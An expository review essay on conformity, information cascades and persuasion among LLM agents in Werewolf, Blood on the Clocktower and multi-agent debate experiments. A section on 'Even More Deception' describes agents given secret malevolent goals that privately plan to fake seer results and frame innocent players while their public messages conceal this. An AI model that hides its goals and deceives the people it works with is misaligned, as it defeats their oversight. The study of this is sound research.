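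Half of the discussions were about which plan to choose and half about which plan to reject. The two persuading groups swapped plans to cancel out any preference for a plan's name. Each of the four arrangements ran 20 times, for a total of 400 votes. When the agents had to choose a plan, the positive group won 88 per cent of the votes in one arrangement and 80 per cent in the other. When they had to reject one, the negative group won 87 per cent in one arrangement and 90 per cent in the other.

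With four speakers on each side and no facts to go on, an impartial group should have split about evenly. The speakers made up claims to support their sides. In a sample discussion, a positive speaker claims to have researched Plan 000 in detail, and a negative speaker says Plan 111 has a proven track record.

Watanabe and Kano suggest that a statement is most persuasive when its tone matches the question. But clarity may have mattered more than emotion, because the winning side also had the simpler case to make each time. When the question was which plan to choose, positive speakers could praise the plan they wanted, while negative speakers had to warn of the harm in not choosing theirs. When the question was which plan to reject, positive speakers had to argue against a plan without criticising it.

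The negative result has replicated more consistently than the positive one. Watanabe and Kano (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 in a Japanese paper whose title translates roughly as *Negative Expressions Can Steer Negative Decisions in Dialogue with Large Language Models*. When the agents had to reject a plan, the negative group won at least 70 per cent of the votes in every condition. When they had to choose one, only Gemini consistently sided with the positive group. GPT-5.2 was fairly evenly divided, and Claude mostly voted for Plan 000, whichever group promoted it. Exiling a player in Werewolf is a decision to reject someone, so it resembles the task where negative statements swayed the vote.

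In the 2025 contest itself, the agent also ended each day's talk with a negative remark about a player it was trying to eliminate when it played the seer, a werewolf or the possessed. In the five-player games where it was the possessed, it tried this 15 times on the first day, and the group eliminated the target 11 times. Random elimination would have produced about three successes. These results can't be attributed to tone alone, because in the typical success the agent had also posed as the seer and reported a false result, as Shion did.

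Most of the failed attempts only hinted that someone was suspicious and didn't call for a vote. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that direct accusations shift listeners' beliefs about twice as much as soft suspicions.

In the 13-player games, Watanabe and Kano's werewolf agents made 27 attempts and succeeded twice, about what chance would give. In one of the two successes, the three werewolves voted for the target without any support from village-side players. Watanabe and Kano think the attempts failed partly because too few agents took part in each one. Four agents had pushed each plan in the experiment, but in the contest at most two went after the same player.

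## How one player's claim becomes the group's view

Yang and colleagues measured how a listener reacts to a single accusation. In an ordinary game, that listener speaks next. If the listener also makes the accusation, the following player hears it twice, often without knowing whether the second speaker is merely repeating the first. This can start an information cascade.

Economists showed in the early 1990s that learning from other people's choices can mislead a group even if all its members are honest and reason perfectly. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip, and 99 of the 100 tips favour B. The one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person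 can infer that tip, which cancels out their own tip for B, so they fall back on the 51 per cent and also choose A. They would have chosen A with either tip, so the people behind them learn nothing from their choice and reason the same way, and all 100 end up at A.

### When following is the right choice

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently developed a similar model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They define a cascade as a situation in which a person's action no longer depends on their private information.

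Their model is easy to apply to Werewolf. Suppose the village has narrowed its search to two suspects, A and B, and exactly one of them is a werewolf. Each player has a private clue that points to the werewolf 70 per cent of the time. For now, assume that all the players are honest, speak in turn, and name a suspect without giving reasons. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own clue.

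- Player 1 names the suspect their clue points to.
- Player 2 does the same. If Player 2's clue disagrees with Player 1's, the two cancel out, and Player 2 goes with their own.
- Player 3 can therefore work out both clues. Suppose both point to A, and Player 3's own clue points to B. The chance of this combination is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if A is the werewolf, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if B is. The odds are 7 to 3 in favour of A, or 70 per cent, so Player 3 should name A.
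- Player 4 knows that Player 3 would have named A with either clue, so Player 4 learns nothing from Player 3 and faces the same choice. Everyone from then on names A.

The players now look unanimous, but their view rests on only two clues. Both clues are right in 49 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 9 per cent. In the remaining 42 per cent they disagree and cancel out, and Players 3 and 4 start afresh. About 15.5 per cent of cascades (0.09/0.58) therefore settle on the wrong suspect.

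Each player has done the best they could with what they knew, but the group has left most of its evidence unused. This reduces accuracy more in larger groups. If seven players wrote down their clues separately and went with the majority, they would be wrong 12.6 per cent of the time, compared with 16.6 per cent if they spoke in turn. With 21 players, the figures would be 2.6 and 15.5 per cent. Perfectly rational following therefore reduces accuracy only modestly in a Werewolf game of normal size.

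Small changes to the rule for ties matter more. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' own version, a player whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin, so Player 2 echoes Player 1 half the time when their clues disagree. This raises the share of wrong cascades from 15.5 to 24.7 per cent. An agent that tends even slightly to agree when in doubt would therefore make its group wrong noticeably more often, even though each of its choices looks reasonable on its own.

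Banerjee calls the harm to later players a "herd externality". In the restaurant example, if the second person had followed their own tip, the third would have known about it and chosen B, and so would everyone after them. Banerjee also shows that people who don't yet know their place in the queue may all prefer a rule that stops the first few from seeing each other's choices.

A cascade is also easy to break. An observer who understands the situation should be only 84.5 per cent confident (0.49/0.58), however many players have joined in, because the later players add no evidence. A seer who has checked one of the suspects has much better evidence and should speak up even against all the other players. Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasize this fragility and use it to explain why a little news can make fashions collapse.

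They also compare their model with one in which people see the earlier clues as well as the earlier choices. In that model, a long enough run of contrary clues eventually changes the group's behaviour, because each clue becomes public even when the person holding it follows the majority. Players in Werewolf can share their clues by giving reasons. A player might say that they will vote for A but saw B defend a known werewolf yesterday. An agent that says only that it agrees adds to the majority without sharing its clue.

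### What changes when some speakers lie

The argument for following other players is weaker in a hidden-role game. In a seven-player game with two werewolves, if only one of the two suspects is a werewolf, an undecided villager has to consider that the other werewolf could be one of the two players who have just agreed.

Suppose that the two speakers are not suspects themselves, and that a villager names whichever suspect their clue points to, while a werewolf always names the innocent one. Two speakers who agree are then right only about 56 per cent of the time. A villager with a contrary clue should put the chance that they are right at 35 per cent and ignore them. If the werewolf instead accuses its partner half the time to blend in, the two speakers are right 78 per cent of the time, and the villager should follow them. Following them becomes the better choice once the werewolf accuses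 its partner more than 30 per cent of the time.

Language model werewolves seem to do this less often. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of games for testing social intelligence, includes Werewolf games with seven models. The share of votes that werewolves cast against their partner ranged from zero for GPT-5-mini to 23 per cent for Gemma3-4B. These figures cover votes rather than accusations, and they include days when nobody suspected the partner. Still, in this simple model, agents that reasoned well would often keep to their own clue when two players agreed against them. Agents that followed the two players anyway would be susceptible in the strict sense.

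Language models sometimes follow the group less readily than they should. *Steering the Herd* (2025) tested how a model updates its beliefs in a setting like the one above. The model reacted too weakly to private clues that matched its existing belief and too strongly to clues that contradicted it. As a result, it needed a stronger public consensus than a perfect reasoner would before it ignored its own information. This is the opposite of the failure that Wang and colleagues described in 2023.

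The result may still be compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model overreacted to advice that contradicted its answer. In both cases the model gave too much weight to information that conflicted with what it already had. If this pattern is general, whether an agent joins a cascade would depend partly on whether it sees the group's opinion before or after its own evidence.

### Herding among 168,480 agents

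In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues let cascades develop by themselves among large numbers of agents. They adapted Music Lab, a well-known study in which people chose songs while seeing how often others had downloaded them.

The researchers generated 48 new songs, which therefore could not have been in any model's training data, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and favourite kinds of music. It saw all the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent's turn.

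For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 separate populations, called "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing any counts, which measured the model's own preference for each song. In eight others, of 720 agents each, the agents saw the current counts next to titles in random order. In the last eight, they saw the counts with the titles sorted by popularity. Counts started at zero in every world.

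The researchers used two main measures. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the popularity of songs in a world moved from the independent choices. It is the sum, over all songs, of each song's share of the recommendations times the logarithm of the ratio between that share and the song's independent share, so it is zero if no song's share changed. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds run under identical conditions. If it is high, the outcome depended on early chance events.

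Seeing the counts changed the results for every model. The models' average divergence was about nine times people's when the list was in random order, and about four times when it was in order of popularity. With the ordered list, GPT-5's divergence was close to people's, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as large.

With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1 per cent. Among the eight models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, a song's share differed by an average of 2.9 percentage points between two worlds with ordered lists, compared with 0.3 points when agents could not see the counts. So a song could be a hit in one world and almost unknown in another, even though the same model was choosing from the same songs.

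The researchers also checked whether the choices of the first 30 agents in a world predicted those of all the later agents. The table compares this with how well the independent choices matched the outcome. All figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Independent choices, random order | First 30 agents, random order | Independent choices, ordered list | First 30 agents, ordered list |
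|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Five reasoning models, average | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Eight other models, average | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Early and late agents run on the same model and probably like the same songs, so a high correlation between the first 30 agents and the outcome does not prove herding. But if shared taste were the whole explanation, 1,440 independent agents should predict the outcome better than the first 30. With the random order, they did so only for people and GPT-5. In the ordered-list worlds of Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents almost entirely determined the outcome.

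### Did the groups correct themselves?

Music Lab's participants largely corrected themselves over time. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 in the version without a popularity ranking and from 0.575 to 0.660 in the version with one. Among the language models, the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero with ordered lists. The researchers add that the models might still have corrected themselves in longer runs.

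The comparison with people is rough. Music Lab's participants listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could also sample as many songs as they liked. For these reasons, Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark. They also point out that people, unlike most of the models, tended to choose from the top of any list, even a random one, which would make people look more prone to herding than they are.

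The comparisons among models are more reliable. More capable models diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between divergence and score on a general intelligence index when the list was ordered by popularity. With the ordered list, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people. Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four reduced average divergence by more than a third, but unpredictability by only about a sixth. Agents apparently rely less on the counts when they have more evidence of their own.

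This result may not carry over to Werewolf, for two reasons. Song recommendations have no correct answer, so an agent that follows the crowd gives up only its own taste. An agent that has seen only 48 titles also has little to go on, so choosing a popular one is sensible, while a villager usually has more evidence and a reason to distrust the other players. Players in a game also hear arguments, whereas these agents saw the crowd's preferences only as numbers. Arguments might expose a weak consensus or make it more convincing.

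### Borrowed reasons in Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower resembles Werewolf but is more complex, because every player has a different character with its own ability. A minority of evil players, led by a Demon, try to mislead the rest. In games among Claude models, agents copied each other's arguments as well as their conclusions.

In one game, a good player called Emily wanted the village to execute Susan, who claimed to be the Investigator and had accused Emily. Investigators can receive false information if another player has poisoned them. Emily said that real Investigators always get true information about her own character, the Virgin, even when poisoned, but the game has no such rule. Three other good players then repeated this false rule in nearly the same words to justify their votes, and they accepted it without question in their private reasoning.

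Emily's ability had already proved that she was on the good side, so the others were right to think she wasn't lying. They seem to have assumed from this that she was also correct. They could have checked her claim against the rules, which were in every agent's prompt. Susan happened to be the Demon, and the good team won.

In another game the Demon, again called Susan, misrepresented the rules. A player with the Empath's ability had learned that both of her neighbours were evil. Susan told the group that this was impossible with only two evil players in the game, unless one was a Spy. The simple answer is that the two neighbours could be the two evil players. John instead replied that Spies register as good, and that the result could come from a Recluse or from someone being drunk or poisoned. Five more players repeated some version of this irrelevant rebuttal, and none gave the simple answer.

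Both groups reached a true conclusion for bad reasons, so a study of votes alone would have counted them as successes. It is also unclear how much the players copied one another. All the players in a game ran on the same kind of model, and Susan had brought up the Spy herself, so several might have made John's mistake independently. The close match in wording makes copying more likely. A cleaner test would be to hide John's reply from some players and check whether they still mentioned the Recluse.

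The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, all well behind current models. The observations come from reading a few dozen games, without counting how often such episodes occurred.

### One vote with GPT-3.5

In *The artificial wolves of Millers Hollow* (2023), Dana, Feuillade–Montixi and Tavernier tried to measure whether werewolves win by persuading villagers, using a small experiment with GPT-3.5 agents. The game lasted one day. Two werewolves and three villagers exchanged 15 messages and then voted once. The werewolves won if the vote eliminated a villager, and a tie counted as a separate outcome.

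The werewolves won 67 per cent of 50 games, compared with the 40 per cent they would have won if everyone had voted at random. The werewolves tended to vote for the same person, which helps them even if they persuade no one. Dana and colleagues estimated that werewolves who coordinated their votes half the time and otherwise voted at random would win 53 per cent. They conclude that the werewolves probably also convinced villagers to vote with them.

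Fifty games are too few to be confident of this. The result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 53 to 78 per cent, and the estimate without persuasion lies at the edge of that range.

Most of the gap also has a simpler explanation. Random voting often produces ties, which don't count as wins for the werewolves. If the players agreed on a target for some arbitrary reason, there would be no ties, and the target would be one of the three villagers 60 per cent of the time. The agents did have such a reason, since they voted against the player called Benjamin far more than his roles justified and rarely against Sophia. Some of the werewolves' success may therefore have come from how easily the group agreed, whoever started the agreement.

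In the more recent games in *SocialGym*, village votes by six of the seven models went to a living werewolf between 59 and 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for random votes. These results don't suggest that villages usually converge on the wrong person. All six models did better on the second day than on the first. Gemma3-4B fell from 42 per cent on the first day to 16 per cent on the second, well below chance, but the second figure rests on only 25 votes. *SocialGym* also counts a vote for a dead player as wrong, so the model may have lost track of who was alive.

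### How many votes a sheriff moves

In *Helmsman of the Masses?*, Du and Zhang (2024) tested whether a trusted leader could win over most of the other players, as we would expect if agents adopted whatever an influential player told them. The leader was a sheriff, who decides the speaking order, speaks last and recommends a vote. In every seven-player game, the sheriff ran on one of eight models, including GPT-4, and the other six players ran on GLM-3. Each model served as sheriff in 30 games. The moderator secretly picked the sheriff but told the players that they had elected one.

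Before acting, each agent guessed every other player's role and gave a confidence from 5 to 10. Du and Zhang turned each guess into a reliability score for that player. If a village-side agent thought the player was a werewolf, the score was 11 minus the confidence. Otherwise, the score was the confidence. With a confidence of 10, a suspected werewolf would therefore score 1 and a suspected villager would score 10. The software then listed statements from players who scored above 6 as potential truths and the rest as potential falsehoods, and showed the agent both lists.

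The scale is odd in the middle. A player whom an agent took for a werewolf with minimum confidence scored 6, while one it took for a villager with minimum confidence scored 5. Both went on the list of potential falsehoods. A village-side player needed a confidence of at least 7 to go on the other list, so the software's design encouraged some scepticism.

Du and Zhang derived two measures of leadership:

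- **Ratio** is the average reliability that the other players gave the sheriff, divided by the average they gave each other. A value above 1 means that they trusted the sheriff more than an ordinary player.
- **Decision Change** compares a practice vote just before the sheriff's speech with the real vote after it. It is the share of the other players who disagreed with the sheriff's choice before the speech and voted for it afterwards.

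A sheriff's speech persuaded only about 4 to 15 per cent of the other players to adopt the sheriff's choice (Decision Change ranged from 0.037 to 0.151, with GPT-4 at 0.107). The more trusted sheriffs were not always more influential. Mistral-7B changed the most votes but had the lowest Ratio (0.820), while GLM-4 had the highest Ratio (1.167) and a Decision Change of 0.113.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents simply believe the last thing they hear. But Decision Change can also be low because few players were left to persuade. The sheriff has heard everyone else, so if it adopts the prevailing opinion, most players will already agree with it. Decision Change can't distinguish a sheriff that follows the group in this way from one that fails to lead it.

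Between 46 and 57 per cent of the players changed their vote after the speech, mostly to someone other than the sheriff's choice. With six players alive, each voter has five others to choose from, so if half the voters switched at random, about 10 per cent would move to the sheriff's choice. The measured effect is about that size. A control in which the agents voted twice with no speech in between would have shown how much of the change was noise.

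A small comparison with people suggests real differences in persuasiveness. When students played the sheriff, in about 20 rounds, their Decision Change was 0.226. In another test, eight students played among GLM-3 agents and gave the GLM-3 sheriff high reliability scores, with a Ratio of 1.341, but the sheriff's Decision Change among the students was only 0.083. Listeners can apparently trust a speaker and still vote differently, so the belief shifts that Yang and colleagues measured may not change votes.

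### One player with a secretly altered goal

A seer who secretly wants the village to lose can earn trust much more easily than a werewolf, because players expect werewolves to lie. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) created such players by giving one agent in an eight-player Werewolf game a different goal without changing its role. An "individualistic" agent cared only about its own survival, and a "malevolent" one wanted its own team to lose. They tested four models, with 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal.

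When every player had the normal goal, the village won about 71 per cent of the time. A malevolent player on the village side reduced this significantly, whatever role that player had. With Qwen 3.5 27B, a malevolent ordinary villager lowered the village's win rate from 70 to 33 per cent. A malevolent seer did the most damage, cutting the win rate by as much as 57 percentage points.

The agents' private reasoning shows that malevolent seers built credibility with genuine results and then invented others. One planned to announce that it had checked a player whom the werewolves had just killed and found them innocent, a safe claim that would make it look like the real seer. It then meant to turn the village against the doctor. Another wanted to "keep momentum" behind the exile of an innocent player, and promised a new check the next morning to satisfy those asking for proof.

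The rules made these claims unusually hard to test. The moderator never revealed the roles of dead players, and votes were secret, so a player who claimed to be the seer and got an innocent player exiled could do it again the next day. Under Game Arena's rules, the exile would have exposed the accuser.

The fall in the win rate does not directly measure how many players believed the lies, because a malevolent seer also withholds true results and votes with the werewolves, which in effect leaves the village with five loyal members instead of six. An individualistic seer revealed its role less often but had no reason to frame innocent players, and it did not significantly lower the village's win rate with any model. Silence alone therefore probably explains only part of the damage. The malevolent villager's effect shows how much harm an agent without special authority can do through a hostile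 vote and misleading talk.

An individualistic doctor, whose only goal was to survive, also hurt the village badly, largely by protecting itself. With Qwen, these doctors protected themselves 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for normal doctors. This could make the village lose even if nobody believed a false statement.

The other players rarely noticed which agents were malevolent. An agent's public messages looked much the same whatever its goal, although its private reasoning was clearly different. Malevolent players received about as many votes against them as loyal ones did. Fauchard and colleagues asked the players twice a day whether anyone was a "Rogue", defining the term for them. For every model, role and goal, more than 90 per cent of the answers were no.

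That answer is more reasonable than it sounds. The players didn't know how common Rogues were, and the prompt told them not to count werewolves who were merely hiding. Other players can't tell a seer who reports a false result from a werewolf pretending to be the seer, so a player could suspect the claim and still correctly see no sign of a Rogue. Asking players whether they believed the seer's latest result would have been a better test of susceptibility.

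Agents given a different goal did not reliably achieve it. *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game*, an earlier version of the work, reports in its abstract that such agents "often succeed in achieving their own objectives". In the later experiments, however, individualistic agents on the village side did not survive significantly more often, even though they said less about their roles. Fauchard and colleagues suggest that staying quiet can look suspicious to the village, while speaking up attracts the werewolves.

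## Why recent claims and agreeing peers carry weight

The last message an agent reads before voting often repeats a point that two or three earlier messages made. If the agent then votes with that message, the reason could be the message's timing, the number of agents who agree with it or its content. The first cause Wang and colleagues suspected was the influence of recent information. To test this, researchers have to change only the order of the messages.

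Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 studied similar situations, but with exam questions, documents and political debates instead of hidden-role games. In these experiments, agreement among peers had a larger and more consistent effect than how recent a claim was. The results don't show a general preference for the latest claim.

### Speaking first and speaking last

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) varied the speaking order in debates among three agents, two running on a weaker model and one on a stronger model. They tested ten such model pairings on 798 multiple-choice questions. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, each seeing everything said so far, and their majority final answer became the group's answer.

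The researchers also asked each model every question alone. When the two models disagreed and the group adopted one model's answer, that model counted as the winner. The strong agent won 79.8 per cent of these contests when it spoke first and 58.8 per cent when it spoke last. The group was also slightly more accurate when the strong agent spoke first (68.8 against 66.4 per cent).

This mainly tests the value of speaking first in the debate. After the first few turns, the agents speak in the same rotation in both versions, so each agent speaks right after the same neighbour. An agent that speaks last in the first round has read two other answers before giving its own. In this case, those answers came from two copies of one model, and the second copy had read the first copy's answer. The strong agent may have lost influence because it faced an apparent majority, which would make this a small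 information cascade.

The first speaker's influence can also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent in all six speaking orders. In the opening rounds, all the agents leaned right if the Republican had spoken first and left if the Democrat had. By the concluding remarks, whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first no longer made much difference.

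Werewolf discussions are short, so even a temporary lead could decide a vote. An early accusation by a werewolf may therefore be more dangerous than a late one. Speaking last gave the sheriffs in Du and Zhang's experiment little advantage.

### Rearranging the same statements

Changing the speaking order also changes what the agents say. Experiments that shuffle finished texts avoid this problem, but their results conflict.

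- *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models contradictory answers from a more and a less trustworthy source. GPT-4o often trusted whichever came last. It also made mistakes when the better source came last, so order explains only some of its errors.
- *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested models that answer questions from retrieved documents. When the documents conflicted, the early ones had a disproportionate influence.
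- Xu, Hooi and Qiao cite another 2026 study, *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, in which viewpoints placed later in the prompt had more influence on the outcome.
- Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, moved an agent's own previous answer from after its peers' answers to before them, which made almost no difference. They did not change the order of the peers.

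The direction of the effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

A date can also make a claim seem recent, regardless of its position in the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added made-up publication dates to passages that models had to rank by relevance. All seven models favoured passages with newer dates, and the dates reversed more than a quarter of Llama 3 8B's choices between two passages. Game logs often number the days and rounds, so an agent might give a claim more weight just because it is labelled Day 3.

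Giving newer information more weight is often correct. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) asked models to resolve conflicts in favour of the most recent source, and they generally did better when that source also came later in the prompt. In Werewolf, a newly revealed role can disprove a theory from the day before.

Researchers could test the effect of order within a game by taking a finished discussion, swapping two accusations that don't refer to each other, and asking a model whom it suspects after each version. Two rival claims to be the seer would be a poor choice because the second claimant may be reacting to the first, so their order is evidence about who is lying that a careful player should consider.

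### Repetition and long histories

Late messages in a discussion tend to repeat earlier ones, so a preference for repeated claims can look like a preference for recent ones. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* found that redundant documents changed models' answers even after the models had seen evidence on both sides, though less than when the models started with only their prior knowledge.

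Unlike a redundant document, which adds no evidence, a second player who repeats an accusation might add some if that player reached the same view independently. An experiment on Werewolf would therefore need to compare one player repeating an accusation with several players making the same one.

The length of the history could matter separately. Wang and colleagues feared that too much history would make agents more susceptible, but none of these experiments lengthens the history while keeping the important claims and their order the same. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) suggests that agents with more peers might spread their attention more thinly, but leaves this to future work.

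Software can also create a recency effect if, as in Game Arena, it cuts the oldest part of a long log.

### How many peers disagree

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested popularity more directly in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. One agent read a question and the answers and reasons of five peers, shown in random order, then chose its own answer. Zero to five of the peers had secret instructions to argue for the same wrong option. The others tried to answer correctly.

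Some of the questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias. Its unambiguous questions include the answer in the text, but its ambiguous ones don't, so the correct choice for those is "unknown". Others came from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and MetaTool, which tests whether a model can tell when it needs a software tool and which one to choose.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on BBQ's questions about race and ethnicity and on MMLU-Pro's science, engineering and maths questions. GPT-4o and o4-mini, a reasoning model, each faced opponents that ran on GPT-4o.

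| Opposing peers | GPT-4o, ambiguous | GPT-4o, unambiguous | o4-mini, ambiguous | o4-mini, unambiguous | GPT-4o, science and maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 53.8 |
| 1 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 51.0 |
| 2 | 98.7 | 97.5 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 66.8 | 88.4 | 41.2 |
| 4 | 47.4 | 59.7 | 54.7 | 82.6 | 29.3 |
| 5 | 23.7 | 51.6 | 27.8 | 71.7 | 19.5 |

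One or two opponents had little effect on the BBQ answers. On the ambiguous questions, GPT-4o's largest drop came between three and four opponents. Counting the agent's own view, three opponents make an even three-to-three split, while four give the wrong answer a four-to-two majority. We'd expect this pattern if the agent was roughly counting how many supported each answer, although fewer opponents were enough to sway o4-mini.

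The prompt encouraged the agents to choose the most common answer. It told them to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain their reasons, and it didn't warn them that peers might lie. An agent that trusted its peers had good reason to follow them, so the results measure a mixture of obedience, reasonable trust and susceptibility.

Werewolf players know from the rules that some of the others will lie, and usually how many. In a seven-player game with two werewolves, a villager who hears five others agree knows that at least three of them are on the village side. That helps the villager judge the claim only if those three didn't get their view from the werewolves.

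A seer who has checked a player is like an agent answering a BBQ question whose text contains the answer. With five opponents, both models kept the right answer much more often on these questions than on ambiguous ones. An ordinary villager on the first day is closer to an agent answering an ambiguous question, except that a vote may force the villager to choose when the honest answer is "unknown". If the BBQ results carry over to games, ordinary villagers should follow an apparent consensus more readily than seers do.

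### Better, longer and more emotional arguments

Ko and colleagues also varied which models the opponents ran on and how they argued. The agent didn't know which models its opponents used, so it could judge their expertise only from what they wrote. A Qwen2.5 7B agent facing three opponents answered 29.9 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly when the opponents ran on the same model, and 22.6 per cent when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. With the same change of opponents, its accuracy in deciding whether a tool was necessary fell from 46.4 to 28.0 per cent.

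Factors other than ability also mattered. GPT-4o did less damage on MMLU-Pro than Qwen2.5 14B, leaving the same agent with 25.2 per cent accuracy. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more easily persuaded by arguments from models in their own family. GPT-4o may also have argued less forcefully for wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, and the accuracy figures can't rule this out.

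Lengthening a single opponent's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs reduced Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on the unambiguous BBQ questions from 81.4 to 71.9 per cent for gender and from 91.4 to 81.2 per cent for race. On MMLU-Pro and MetaTool, accuracy did not fall by more than three percentage points in any category. The effect is therefore less general than the paper's emphasis on a "dominant speaker" suggests.

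Longer arguments also contain more points, so the agent may have responded to the content. Formatting seems to matter little. On the gender questions, five-sentence arguments averaged 117 words and one-paragraph arguments averaged 111, and accuracy was almost the same (77.5 and 77.2 per cent).

Finally, groups of three opponents presented themselves as experts, stressed logic and evidence, or appealed to emotion. None of these styles made them consistently more persuasive to the 7B model. The 14B model was more easily swayed by the first two styles on MMLU-Pro and by all three on ambiguous BBQ questions, where they lowered its score by up to seven points. The styles had no effect on unambiguous BBQ questions.

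Style may matter more in Werewolf, because players often have no text that settles the question. But Werewolf players usually claim authority by claiming a role, and the real seer may object to a false seer claim, a risk the "experts" in these tests did not face.

### Peers from the same group

An agent's response may also depend on who its peers are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, had 12 open-weight models answer nine kinds of question after seeing seven peers agree on a wrong answer. On average, the models switched to the peers' answer in 13.3 per cent of trials. Ko and colleagues found a much stronger effect with five opponents, though the models, questions and prompts all differed.

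The researchers then added group labels. For example, they told a model that it belonged to Group Blue and that the others belonged to either Blue or Green. Other versions divided the participants into AIs and humans, or into the model's own family and GPT models. The table gives the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer, which was 13.3 per cent without labels.

| Division | All peers in the model's group | All peers in the other group |
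|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI and human | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Model families | 16.4 | 6.9 |

The results for humans and for peers from the model's own family were not statistically distinguishable from 13.3 per cent, but the other results were.

The blue and green labels don't indicate who is right, yet green peers had less than a third of the influence of unlabelled ones. This made the models more accurate here only because the peers were always wrong. A model that dismisses peers for being green would also dismiss them when they were right.

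Labels also changed the effect of a single peer who gave the correct answer. When that peer belonged to the same group as the wrong majority, the models conformed about as much as before. When the majority was from the model's own group and the correct peer was from the other, conformity rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent, averaged over the three divisions. With the groups reversed, it fell from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent. Most of these identity effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

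Information about the peers' reliability also affected conformity. It rose to 19.6 per cent when Soffer and colleagues described the peers as "safety-aligned" and fell to 6.2 per cent when they described the peers as lacking that status.

In a hidden-role game the real groups are secret, and every werewolf claims to be a villager. If such claims work like group labels, a werewolf could gain trust by talking about "us villagers". But Soffer and colleagues put the labels in the prompt, where there was no reason to doubt them, so a player's own claim may have less effect. Showing which model controls each player could also create alliances unrelated to the roles.

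### How sure the agent was to begin with

Agents that yield to others may do so because they were unsure of their own answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question up to 100 times and seeing how much its answers varied. Their measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the model's answers that went to option a, and the sum runs over all the options it chose. If a model answers A eight times and B twice, the entropy is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits. Ten identical answers would give 0 bits, five of each would give 1 bit, and an even split among four options would give 2 bits.

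In the second step, the model chose from four options. The researchers then suggested a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between that option and its original answer. The table shows the percentage of times models switched to the fifth option.

| Questions | Seven models, zero entropy | Seven models, above zero | GPT-5.4, zero entropy | GPT-5.4, above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
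| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 | 13.9 | 29.9 |

Most of the models switched more often as their entropy rose. On the economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 7.0 per cent of cases when its entropy was zero and 77.2 per cent when it was higher, with the rate approaching 100 per cent near 2 bits. Olmo 3.1 32B's switch rate hardly changed with entropy on two of the four sets.

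Uncertainty is only part of the explanation, since models also gave up answers they had chosen every time. GPT-5.4's answers varied on only about 10 per cent of the economics questions. Judging by the table and the model's overall switch rate of 7.1 per cent, these questions produced about 30 per cent of its switches, and the other 70 per cent came from questions on which it had seemed certain.

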